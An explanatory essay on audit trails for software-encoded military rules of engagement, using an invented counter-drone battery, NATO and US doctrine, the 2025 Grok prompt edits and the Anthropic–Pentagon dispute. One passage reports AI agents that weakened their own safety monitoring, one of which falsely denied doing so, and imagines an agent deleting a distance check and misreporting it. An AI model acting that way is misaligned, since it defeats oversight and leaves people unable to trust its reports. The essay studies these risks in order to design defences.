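# Audit Trails and Readable Change Records for Encoded Rules of Engagement

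## How rules of engagement are changed on paper and in software

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that set out when, where, how and against whom armed forces may use force. Troops receive them as annexes to operation orders, formatted messages and pocket cards. If a weapon system's software applies the rules, someone must also write them as settings or logic that a program can read, such as a list of target classes, a minimum certainty or a distance to keep from a hospital. These are encoded engagement rules, and a person with the right access can change one by altering a single number.

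An audit trail for encoded rules is the set of records that lets an outsider later reconstruct every change to those rules. It is made up of change records, each stating what changed and why, who asked for the change, who reviewed and authorised it, and when it takes effect and expires. A record is readable if a commander or military lawyer who does not read code can tell from it whom the change newly permits the weapon to attack. People who must approve or object to a change use the record beforehand, and investigators use it after an incident to establish which rules were in force. Armed forces have long had a paper system for written orders that meets many of the same needs.

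### Orders, policy and law

Real rules of engagement are nearly always classified, so the best public description of the paper system is a training text, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) wrote it for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Italy so that officers from different countries could discuss the subject without quoting secret documents. The US Naval War College's journal later published a similar guide, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*. According to the Sanremo handbook, the rules are guidance in some countries and binding commands in others. In both cases they grant or limit authority to use force, position units and employ particular capabilities, but they do not assign missions or give tactical instructions.

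In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules of engagement and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them, under an instruction of June 2005 that the Department of Defense (2023) released in part after a freedom of information request. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) cites that instruction as the current one. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, authorises the rules when it approves the operational plan. Commanders at any level may request a change, with reasons, through their chain of command, but under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) only the Council can authorise it.

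Rules of engagement are separate from the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, which comes from treaties and custom and binds the parties to a conflict whatever their orders say. Lange (2015), a legal adviser, describes rules of engagement as orders that must respect the law but also meet political and operational needs. Cole and colleagues likewise say that the rules may restrict targeting further than the law does but must never permit targeting that the law forbids. For example, the law prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but a commander may prohibit any attack in which collateral damage is foreseeable at all.

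A soldier can therefore break an order without breaking the law. Allies have disagreed in writing about whether a soldier can also obey an order and still break the law. NATO's air doctrine, *AJP-3.3*, stated that an action's conformity with the rules in force "does not guarantee its lawfulness", and the United States entered a reservation against that statement. Lists of protected places can also blur the line between law and policy. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Germany points out that striking an entity on the no-strike list may violate the law or only policy, depending on why it was listed. If the list gives names and coordinates but no reasons, a later reader cannot tell which applies.

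Armed forces also differ on whether commanders may take an action that the rules do not mention. Cole and colleagues adopt a restrictive approach, in which a commander has no authority for a measure that no rule covers, except in self-defence. The US standing rules let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has reserved or restricted it. Human staffs know their own force's convention, but a programmer has to encode it as a default, so whether a missing rule forbids or permits an action depends on which army's software is reading the rules.

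Commanders can tighten rules of engagement themselves, but loosening them requires higher authority. Under the Sanremo scheme, a commander may restrict the use of rules already issued but cannot authorise anyone to exceed them. US commanders may likewise tighten rules that the Secretary of Defense has approved, though they must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, as soon as practicable. A reviewer therefore needs to know first whether a change tightens or loosens the rules, because that determines who must sign it.

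### The paper trail, message by message

Drafters start from a numbered menu of rules. Cole and colleagues list model rules in series, each covering one kind of activity, with a letter for each option. Series 23 covers warning shots. Rule 23 A prohibits them, 23 D permits them, and 23 B and 23 C permit them only near certain elements or to enforce certain instructions. Series 31 covers the identification of targets. Rule 31 A requires identification by eye, binoculars included, while 31 C lets the drafter require some number or combination of means from a list that includes thermal imaging and flight path correlation. Many rules contain the word SPECIFY in capitals, where the drafter must fill in a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a form of conduct. Spare letters are left for unforeseen rules. The US standing rules have a comparable menu of numbered "supplemental measures". Numbers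 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Secretary of Defense's approval, and 100 to 599 let commanders limit the use of force.

Changes to the rules in force travel in three types of message. A commander who wants a rule added, altered or cancelled sends a request (ROEREQ). A higher headquarters answers with an authorisation or a denial (ROEAUTH). The commander who receives the answer passes the result down to the units in an implementation message (ROEIMP), which may add guidance, impose further restrictions or withhold a rule that the higher headquarters has granted. In Lange's account of the NATO version, the request and the implementation are military steps, and the decision between them is political.

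Each message has a serial number and the same five paragraphs: the justification, the new rules, the rules cancelled, the rules remaining in force, and remarks. The fourth paragraph must reproduce in full every rule still in force, so a commander who keeps only the latest message has the complete set. A request must also explain what will happen if the higher authority refuses it.

The handbook illustrates this sequence with a training scenario in which a naval force is enforcing United Nations sanctions against a country named ALPHA. Warships from neighbouring BRAVO are harassing the force, and smugglers are using BRAVO's territorial sea. The force commander requests two rules. Rule 20 D would permit force, including deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission, and 50 F, drafted under a spare letter, would permit entry into BRAVO's waters. The higher commander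 grants 20 D and refuses 50 F, citing a pending diplomatic effort by the UN Secretary-General. The implementation message repeats both decisions to the task force and lists the eight existing rules. Two of these, one on disabling fire and one on boarding ships whose crews do not comply, are "retained", meaning that they have no effect until a named commander activates them.

Even this model contains an error. The first paragraph of the authorisation lists 20 C as the rule the commander has approved, but the second sets out 20 D. Rule 20 C was already in force and the request was for 20 D, so a reader can tell that the first paragraph has the wrong letter. Readers can catch such errors because the format repeats the same information in several places and in plain words.

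For a force drawn from several countries, planners condense the result into a matrix, with rules down the side and nations across the top. Each cell holds YES, NO or a YES with a footnote such as "only with permission from higher authority". The handbook's sample matrix contains a second slip, in a row labelled "23A Warning shots" that has a YES for three of the four nations. In the menu, 23 A is the rule that prohibits warning shots. An officer reading the label would understand that three navies may fire warning shots, but a program that looked the rule up by its number would load the prohibition.

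The US instruction adds two devices that date from loose-leaf binders. A list of effective pages lets the holder check that the copy is complete and current. A record of changes has columns for each change's number, its date, the date someone entered it, and that person's name. The two dates can differ, since a change can exist for some time before a given copy reflects it. Cole and colleagues expect a commander to activate a retained rule by the quickest means available and confirm it formally afterwards, so a rule can also apply in the field before any written record of it exists.

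The paper system records decisions well. It names the requester and the approver, preserves the reasons, and keeps refusals as well as grants, and a missing serial number shows that a message was lost. It is weaker as a history, because a unit that follows the advice to keep only the latest message discards the earlier ones, and an investigator then depends on the archives of higher headquarters. The messages also don't show what a gunner at the end of the chain understood the rules to be. Training and ROE cards are supposed to close that gap, and encoding the rules closes it differently, because the software applies exactly what the file contains.

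### Version 41: a rule as a file

The following example is invented. A battery that shoots down drones holds a rule file, now at version 41:

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: rule file, counter-drone battery
version:             41
target_classes:      [armed_drone]
min_confidence:      0.95
protected_sites:     protected_site_list
min_distance_m:      500
human_confirmation:  every_shot
```

- `version` numbers the file, so that people can refer to it. It has no effect on what the battery does.
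- `target_classes` lists what the battery may fire at. Its sensors follow each flying object as a "track", and a classifier, a trained model, sorts the tracks into classes such as bird, light aircraft, unarmed drone and armed drone. Only the last is on the list.
- `min_confidence` is the lowest classifier score at which the software treats the label as good enough. A score of 0.95 means that the classifier is right 95 times in 100 only if someone has tested it and found that its scores match its results under the conditions at hand.
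- `protected_sites` points to a separate list of places such as hospitals and schools, with their coordinates.
- `min_distance_m` is the no-fire distance around each of those places, in metres.
- `human_confirmation` requires a person to approve every shot.

All the conditions must hold at the same time. In the invented example, a track that the classifier labels an armed drone with a score of 0.97, 800 metres from the nearest listed site, goes to the operator for a decision. A track with a score of 0.93 does not, and neither does one with a score of 0.97 at 450 metres.

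In the Sanremo menu's terms, such a file is a few SPECIFY blanks with the values filled in. Rule 30 A permits attack on declared hostile forces within a given area, 30 C prohibits attack on specified property, and a drafter could write the confidence score as a new rule under one of the spare letters of series 31. But the file leaves out the sentences around the blanks, which carried some of the meaning. The written order would have been "do not engage within 500 metres of a protected site". Someone turning it into software must decide whether to measure from the drone, the point of interception or the place where debris will fall, and whether exactly 500 metres counts as inside. Those decisions are in the program that reads the file, so a lawyer who approves the file has not seen them.

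The gap between order and setting is clearer with self-defence. Every model card in the Sanremo handbook opens by stating that nothing in the rules limits the soldier's right to act in self-defence, and NATO doctrine takes the same position. Version 41 has no such line. Suppose a drone is diving at the invented battery and the classifier scores it at 0.93. The crew's orders allow them to defend themselves, but the file blocks the shot, so they can't fire unless they have some other way to do it. Someone drafting encoded rules therefore has to write in the self-defence exception that a paper order could cover with a general statement at the top of the card.

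The file also records much less about the decision than the message did. The next table compares the five paragraphs of the Sanremo format with the same information in the invented file.

| Paragraph of the message | In the Sanremo scenario | In the invented rule file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Justification | BRAVO's warships are harassing the force | Absent |
| 2. New rules | 20 D, in full | The new value, with nothing to mark it as new |
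| 3. Rules cancelled | None | The old value, overwritten |
| 4. Rules remaining in force | Eight rules, in full | All current settings |
| 5. Remarks | 50 F refused, pending diplomacy | Absent |

Only the fourth paragraph, the one a machine needs in order to operate, remains intact. The requester, the approver and the reasons are gone, and so is the distinction between tightening and loosening. A battery commander could properly raise the invented threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 on local authority, while lowering it to 0.90, as version 42 will, requires approval from above, yet both edits are made the same way at the keyboard.

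Software engineers have tools that restore part of what is missing. Version control software stores every saved version of a file, along with who saved it, when, and a comment, and can show the lines that differ between any two versions. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a headquarters and a battery can compare hashes over the radio to check that they hold the same version 41. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key, and it shows that the key's holder approved exactly this file. A log is a list of records in order of entry, and engineers can make it tamper-evident, meaning that a checker can detect later alteration or deletion. None of these tools supplies the reason for a change or establishes that the key's holder had the authority to make it, so people still have to write those things down, as they do in the first paragraph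 of the message.

### How far encoding has gone

Much of the writing on rules of engagement and artificial intelligence concerns rules that people must follow when they use machines. In *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, Vestner (2024) proposes using ordinary rules of engagement to govern how forces use AI, because they are specific and concrete yet flexible. He considers them particularly useful for regulating human control. An order that a person must confirm every shot would fit that proposal and require no code. Encoding goes further by putting the rule in the machine's software.

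The longest-running public research on that step comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues describe the approach in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018). They write a robot's orders as a series of goals in a fixed vocabulary that both people and software can read. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, which means the robot cannot continue without breaking a constraint. The outcome determines which goal comes next. Humans attach the constraints, including those on the use of force. Before the mission, a program checks the orders against a formal model of mission structure for logical or legal contradictions. This approach simplifies record-keeping because the order and the code are one document, so nobody has to translate between them or keep two versions consistent.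 However, officers must draft in the fixed vocabulary, and the check can find contradictions but cannot determine whether a specified distance, such as 500 metres, is right. The work is a research programme and does not show that any navy issues its rules of engagement in this form.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, a registry in which every AI system is anchored to one or more identified legal persons. Cryptography ties each registered system to "smart legal instruments", legal documents that software evaluates each time the system acts. An instrument can include a clause that brings in the legislation and court decisions applying at that moment. The paper is mainly about commercial and government AI agents, but its definition of an agent extends to autonomous weapon systems, and its discussion of defence treats the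 mission plan as a smart legal instrument. Since rules of engagement are normally included in the operation order or attached to it, an executable mission plan would be a natural place for executable rules.

Blycha and colleagues start from the problem that version 41 raises. They argue that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Likewise, a login record at the invented battery would show that an account could edit the file, but not whether its user was entitled to relax a rule. The registry is so far only a proposed architecture, and Blycha and colleagues still list the protocol specification, a formal threat model and empirical validation as open questions.

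The US Air Force is much closer to fielding something different, its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. This government-owned standard defines the interfaces between an aircraft and the autonomy software that flies its missions, so that one company's software can run on another company's airframe. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that the service validated the architecture in February 2026 on several types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones meant to fly alongside crewed jets, and in April asked for nearly $1 billion to buy the first batch. In one four-hour test flight that February, a person on the ground gave high-level commands, and Collins Aerospace software interpreted and carried them out on a General Atomics aircraft.

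The Air Force has standardised how the software and the aircraft exchange data, but the Lieber Institute's account describes no common format for rules of engagement. The records it credits to the architecture are simulation logs, hardware tests and flight data. These help a weapons reviewer judge whether the software behaves predictably, but an investigator could not learn from them who had authorised a threshold. Public documents generally reveal little about how weapons already in service store their engagement rules, so the military evidence is mostly doctrine for rules on paper and designs or test flights for rules in software.

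Interchangeable software also makes record-keeping harder. The program that interprets a rule file can change while the file stays the same, even in mid-flight, as a demonstration in April 2026 showed. The file's version number is therefore no longer enough to establish what the weapon will do. The Lieber Institute adds that rapid over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records current. A commander had to read a paper message before anything changed, but a software update can reach the aircraft without anyone reading it first.

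## How a targeting rule can change without being noticed

A silent edit is a change to encoded rules, or to their effect, that someone entitled to know about it cannot see. An edit can therefore be silent to some people and not to others. Boeing's engineers knew about flight-control software on the 737 MAX that many of its pilots had never heard of. Similarly, a weapon's manufacturer may have full records of a change that the battery commander never receives. A silent edit can be legal, and people doing routine maintenance can make one without realising it.

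### What can change in version 41

The battery in this example and all its details are invented. Its rule file has six lines, but the file's effect can change in more than six ways, several of which leave the file unchanged.

The simplest edit replaces one number with another. Version 42 will lower the minimum confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 and the no-fire distance from 500 metres to 300. Shortening the distance by 40% shrinks the area of the protected circle around each site by 64%, from about 0.79 square kilometres to 0.28. Nobody can work out the effect of the lower confidence from the file alone, because it depends on how many tracks score between 0.90 and 0.95 and how many of those are armed drones. Comparing hashes or lines easily reveals a changed number, but the change can still go unnoticed if the editor leaves "41" at the top of the file and everyone else checks only the version number.

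A temporary exception can also remain in place after its authority expires. Suppose the battery's commander obtains genuine approval to cut the distance from 500 metres to 300 for 24 hours during a raid, and everyone concerned knows of the edit. After 24 hours the authority lapses, but the setting stays at 300 until someone remembers to restore it. A log of edits doesn't record the lapse, because nobody edited anything at that moment. To prevent this, the software would have to store the expiry time and restore the 500-metre setting automatically.

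Other settings depend on information outside the file. Deleting a clinic from the separate list of protected sites removes its no-fire zone, even though the distance in the rule is still 500 metres. A mistyped coordinate can also leave the clinic unprotected, because an error of 0.01 degrees of latitude moves its recorded location by about 1.1 kilometres, more than twice the no-fire distance. Similarly, if engineers widen the definition of `armed_drone` to include any drone with a load slung beneath it, a drone carrying blood to a hospital becomes a possible target, though the class name in the file stays the same.

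Programs also need defaults, the values they use when a file gives none. Suppose someone mistypes `human_confirmation` as `human_confirm`. A strict program rejects the file, but a lenient one ignores the unrecognised line and applies its default. If a software update has changed that default from confirming every shot to confirming only the first, the crew no longer confirms the later shots. The order of rules can matter too. It makes no difference in version 41, where all the conditions must hold together, but it would if a drafter added the self-defence exception that the file lacks. The crew could then shoot at a drone diving on them 200 metres from a hospital if the program checked the exception before the protected sites, but not if it checked the protected sites first. Swapping the two lines would change the outcome without altering a word or number in either.

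Replacing the classifier changes which aircraft reach the 0.95 threshold. Suppose the old model gave a survey drone with a camera pod under its body a score of 0.91 for "armed drone", and a retrained model gives it 0.96. The system now presents the survey drone to the operator as a target. The engineers who retrained the model to recognise new types of aircraft may not know that they have changed a rule of engagement.

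If headquarters and the battery compare only the hashes of their rule files, they will miss a changed list, definition, default or model. They also have to compare the software, trained models, lists and defaults that determine how the battery applies the rules.

Finally, someone can alter the change record without changing anything on the battery. An editor might delete the entry for version 42, replace the approver's name, or backdate the entry so that rules that took effect on Wednesday appear to cover a shot fired on Tuesday. A gap in the version numbers would reveal a deletion, as a missing serial number does with paper messages, unless the editor renumbers the later entries. Even when the file and the record are both accurate, the screen that displays the change can mislead a reviewer.

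### Grok's instructions in 2025

Several of these edits happened in public to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok works from a system prompt, plain-language instructions that the company places before each conversation. An employee can change the chatbot's behaviour by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, without changing the underlying model, much as an edit to the invented rule file changes what the battery may fire at without changing its classifier.

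On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence, in reply to unrelated questions. A user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary received an explanation of the claim, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late the next day, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at "approximately 3:15 AM PST", directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

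As a change record, that statement has large gaps. It gives the time in "PST", but California was on daylight time in May, so the time could be off by an hour. It omits the words the editor added, the editor's name and how the edit got past review. Platformer reports that someone deleted many of the replies within a few hours, so part of the evidence was also gone. One user received a reply from Grok blaming "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's answer about its own instructions is generated text and cannot replace a log.

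An employee had changed the prompt without approval once before, in February. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the employee thought the edit would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", in a post that the programmer Willison quotes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The later edit, which bypassed xAI's review process, came within three months.

After the May edit, xAI promised a 24-hour monitoring team and extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a code-storage website where anyone can compare versions line by line. Over the 4 July weekend, readers could see that xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called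 itself "MechaHitler", and anyone following the published prompts could identify that instruction as a likely cause.

xAI blamed something else. In a statement late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company traced the posts to an update made at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July to "an upstream code path", meaning code that feeds into the bot. The update had brought back a set of deprecated instructions, ones the company had retired, and it was live for 16 hours. One of the revived lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reply to posts "just like a human". To find them, the engineers ran ablations, experiments in which they remove parts of a system and see whether the fault persists.

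In August Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave lawmakers the same explanation in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. She wrote that the update had "inadvertently activated" the old instructions, and that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. If her account is right, the July episode is a real case of an old default coming back. The equivalent at the invented battery would be a software update that restores a setting left over from a live-fire exercise, while version 41 stays unchanged in its folder.

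Outsiders could not confirm xAI's explanation from the public record. Willison found that the line about politically correct people did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating the repository automatically with each deployment. That would have kept the published prompts current, but it would not have exposed instructions stored in other code unless xAI published those too. The visible edit was also a plausible cause, and it pushed in a similar direction to the hidden one, so outsiders had no good way to separate their effects.

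Readers could follow a later correction because the published record covered the relevant text. In mid-July xAI found that Grok, when asked its surname, searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, and when asked for an opinion, looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI explained both problems and published the fix, so readers could compare the old and new text and knew the reason for the change. Willison (2025) linked to the exact lines that had changed, including a new instruction for Grok to rely on its own independent analysis.

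By November the repository included the prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It was less clear how xAI had tightened its internal review. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked the company which of the checks it had promised in May were in place.

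People noticed both the May and the July changes within hours because Grok answers in public and the effects were obvious. A change to a weapon's rules would be much harder to notice. If someone cut the invented battery's no-fire distance from 500 metres to 300, nothing would look different until an armed drone flew between 300 and 500 metres from a listed site, which might take months.

### Who might make the edit, and what a record can do

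A record can prevent an edit if the weapon loads only configurations that have a valid approval. It can reveal an edit if it alerts someone the editor did not tell. Otherwise it only documents the edit for anyone who looks later. Which of these is possible depends largely on who makes the change.

Careless or hurried operators are the easiest case because they aren't trying to hide their mistakes. If the invented battery's software requires a second person's approval, it will prevent many slips, and if it enforces an expiry time, a forgotten exception won't stay in force. But reviewers get tired too. If the second person also reads 0.90 as 0.95, the mistake will pass review and the record will show that both people approved it.

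System administrators can often write to both the rule file and the log, so an administrator can change a targeting rule and then remove the record of the change. The log can still reveal the change if an independent witness holds a copy of its latest hash that the administrator cannot access. Preventing the change requires a system that lets administrators install rule files but not approve them.

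An intruder who uses a stolen account appears in the log under the account owner's name. The battery can still block the intruder's edit if it accepts only digitally signed files and the signing key is on a separate device. If the intruder has also stolen the key, the log shows what looks like a proper approval by an innocent officer. The edit is then discovered only if that officer receives a notice of the change and realises that somebody else made it.

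Contractors supply the software and models that apply the rule file, so they can change the rules' effect without opening the file. The Pentagon made this argument in a court filing against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, warning that the company could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see into it or technically control it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also said that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

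Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

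The Pentagon warned about what the company could do, and a customer can guard against part of that without trusting either side's assurances. If the armed force records the hash of the model it tested and sets its systems to load only that model, the contractor cannot swap in a different one unnoticed. Checking the hash cannot detect behaviour that was already in the model on delivery. Only testing can find such behaviour, and only in the situations the testers think to try.

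AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly maintain software. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent tidying up the invented battery's code might remove a distance check because it looks redundant, then report that it changed nothing important. The agent's report is therefore poor evidence of what it did. A log that separate software writes and the agent cannot edit would reveal the change. The battery could also block the change by requiring a human signature that the agent cannot produce.

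The hardest person to guard against is a senior official who has the authority to make the change and wants no trace of it. Checks on authority won't stop the edit, because the approval is valid, and the official can tell a subordinate in person to make the change without logging it. If the battery loads only signed files, someone has to sign, so the official must leave a trace or find people willing to bypass the mechanism. Even then, the official may be able to classify the record, so it reveals the change only if a copy automatically goes to someone outside that official's control.

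Lawmakers saw a similar problem in a contractor's owner. Days after the July episode, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI for a version of Grok. Ten House Democrats asked in a letter whether xAI's owner, Elon Musk, could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" it, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that xAI had been cleared for classified Pentagon systems by March 2026. The lawmakers' question would be relevant to any supplier whose software applied rules of engagement, though xAI's clearance does not mean that Grok does.

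### A limit raised by order

Officials can also change a number openly within the chain of command without the public knowing. On 26 December 2024, *The New York Times* published an investigation into Israel's targeting rules in Gaza, based on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources. As Ynetnews summarised it, at 1:00 p.m. on 7 October 2023, during the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the military command issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. The limit was five for some strikes and rarely rose to ten or more.

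The new order also let the military attack a wider range of people at that risk. Country News, an Australian outlet, reported that the military could now strike rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. A second order, at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, limited the number of civilians that all strikes combined could endanger to 500 a day. The command removed that limit two days later. From November it tightened the rules, halving the number of civilians that a strike on a low-priority target could endanger, but the rules remained much looser than before the war.

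The Israeli military confirmed to the *Times* that its rules had changed after 7 October. It said its forces had consistently used means and methods that comply with the law, and that the circumstances were "unprecedented and hardly comparable to other theaters of hostilities worldwide". A senior officer told the newspaper that the military had let lower-ranking officers approve strikes because it believed Israel faced an existential threat and had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly.

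The officers who approved strikes knew about the change because they needed to know the new limits. Whether anyone else was entitled to know is a matter of law and politics. The *Times* told the public about the change more than 14 months after the first order, but outsiders had inferred a change from its effects much earlier. About two months into the war, a writer for Just Security noted that Israel's targeting rules had "apparently changed", citing the scale of civilian deaths and anonymous officials. The monitoring group Airwars later documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, and the *Times* used that count to show the effect of the new policy, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Such counts can show that more people are dying, but not who changed which limit, or when.

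Even people who could read the orders might have disagreed about what a number meant. Military sources told the *Times* that the cap of 500 was a precaution to restrict the number of strikes each day. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argued that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota of permissible deaths. A file containing only the value 500 would support either reading, so the file also needs to include the reason for the limit.

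No public evidence shows that the limit of 20 was a setting in software. Officers applied it to an estimate of how many civilians a strike would endanger. The *Times* found that they often relied on a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone activity across a wide area rather than close surveillance of the building. The effect of the limit depends on such a model, just as the effect of the invented battery's 0.95 threshold depends on its classifier. If the model estimated 15 civilians in a building where 30 were sheltering, the strike would fall within the limit. Revising the model could therefore change which strikes officers were allowed to approve, even if the limit in the order stayed at 20.

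## What a complete change record contains

A rule file holds only its current values, so a complete record must include every version of the rules and an entry explaining each change from one version to the next.

### Keeping every version

Programmers keep such histories with version control software, most often Git. Git stores each version whole, together with the editor's name, the date, the comment and the hash of the previous version. It computes a hash over all of this and uses the result as the new version's identifier.

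Each version contains the hash of the one before, so the versions form a chain. Suppose someone edits the invented battery's history, changing the distance stored in version 41 from 500 metres to 300. Version 41's hash changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in version 42. To hide the edit, the editor has to rebuild version 42 and every later version, which changes all their hashes. Anyone who wrote down the old hash of the latest version can then see that the history is different.

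A reversal should be a new version too. If the battery's commander decides that version 42 was a mistake, the commander should issue version 43 with version 41's values. The history then shows when the battery operated under the looser rules. Deleting version 42 would destroy the record of the rules that governed any shot fired during that period.

One control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of computer system safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has organisations keep earlier configurations so that they can return to them. Each organisation chooses how many to keep. Three might be enough to recover from a bad update, but an investigator may need a version from years ago, so a weapon's history should keep every version.

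Ordinary Git is weak evidence of who did what. It takes the author's name and the date from the user's own computer without checking them, so anyone who can save to the shared history can record a change under a colonel's name and with a false date. A user with sufficient rights can also replace the shared history with a rewritten one, and Git eventually deletes the versions that no longer belong to it. Administrators can forbid such rewriting, but they can also allow it again. Digital signatures and outside witnesses can make up for much of this.

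Git's commit message is also free text. An editor can enter "update threshold" instead of a full explanation, and the message field does not prompt them to name an approver.

### The record for version 42

A form with fixed fields solves that problem. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) includes a sample change request with 16 numbered fields, followed by space for the decision and signatures. Besides a description and justification, the form has fields for the other systems the change will affect, the consequences of not making it, and how to undo it.

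The following record combines such fields with those of a paper ROE message. Every detail in it is invented.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Change | Rule file of Battery 3, version 41 to version 42 |
| Settings | Minimum confidence 0.95 to 0.90; no-fire distance 500 m to 300 m |
| Direction | Loosens both rules, so needs approval from above the battery |
| Urgency | Scheduled |
| Requester | Commander, Battery 3, 8 March 2026 |
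| Reason | Three armed drones hit the fuel depot on 5 and 7 March. Two had scored 0.92 and 0.93. The third scored 0.98 but stayed within 420 m of a clinic while in range. |
| If refused | Further hits on the depot are likely until a second battery arrives in about ten days |
| Source order | ROEAUTH 017, answering ROEREQ 022 |
| Legal reviewer and advice | Legal adviser, task force headquarters: lawful while a person confirms every shot. The 300 m figure relies on a debris estimate for interceptions below 400 m altitude. |
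| Tests run | Replay of 2,000 recorded tracks with classifier 12. Sixty tracks labelled "armed drone" scored at least 0.90 but below 0.95: 51 armed drones, 7 unarmed drones, 2 light aircraft. No live test of the shorter distance. |
| Objections | Civil affairs officer asked to keep 500 m around the clinic. Overruled, because drones approach the depot past the clinic. |
| Authorising officer | Commander, task force, 10 March 2026, 16:20 UTC |
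| Units and area | Battery 3 only, northern sector |
| Effective time | 11 March 2026, 06:00 UTC |
| Expiry | 10 April 2026, 06:00 UTC; version 43 then restores version 41's values |
| Record time | 10 March 2026, 16:45 UTC |
| Confirmed loaded | 11 March 2026, 06:04 UTC |
| If the update fails | Battery keeps version 41 and reports to headquarters |

The requester, legal reviewer and authorising officer are three different people because the check does little if one officer fills all the roles. A real record would give their names as well as their posts. The record cites the source order as the authority for the new numbers, so an investigator can look up ROEAUTH 017 and see whether it permits 300 metres. The authorising officer's name shows only that someone approved the change.

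A separate reason for each setting lets the higher commander grant one request and refuse the other, as the commander in the Sanremo scenario did. Here two drones are evidence for the lower threshold, but only one is evidence for the shorter distance. Later reviewers can also check whether each reason still holds. If the army moves its fuel elsewhere in the last week of March, version 42 is no longer justified, even if it has not expired.

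The record has to include the legal advice in full, with its conditions, because a ticked box marked "legal review" wouldn't show how much the advice depends on other settings. This adviser's approval depends on a human confirming every shot. If someone later relaxes that requirement, a reader of the record can see that the advice on version 42 no longer holds. The altitude condition is a different problem because the rule file has no setting for altitude. Either the programmers add one or the crew has to apply the condition themselves, and the legal adviser should know which.

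The test results give the authorising officer a reason for caution, because only 51 of the 60 newly eligible tracks (85%) were armed drones, although the classifier had scored all of them at 0.90 or more. With so few tracks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92%. The entry also states that nobody tested the shorter distance in live firing, so that a later reader won't assume the tests covered both changes.

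The record should include objections even when the commander overrules them. After an accident at a clinic, for example, a recorded objection would establish that the commander knew of the danger and had weighed it. Some officers may object less freely if they know their words will be on file, but without the record an investigator would have to rely on people's memories.

The record should name the units and area the change covers, so that another battery doesn't adopt the new values just because they look current. It also needs separate times for when the change was decided, when it was logged, when it was due to take effect and when it was loaded. In this case the battery went on using version 41 for four minutes after version 42 should have applied, so a shot at 06:02 would have followed the older, stricter file.

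*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a framework for AI agents that defend computer networks, proposes measuring "evidence completeness", the fraction of required items that are available after an incident. The pass mark is 0.95, though operators can change it. A record with 20 required items would therefore pass with one missing, even if that item were the authorising officer's name. To prevent this, the software should refuse to load a rule file whose record lacks certain fields, whatever its score.

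### Why the rule file needs a manifest

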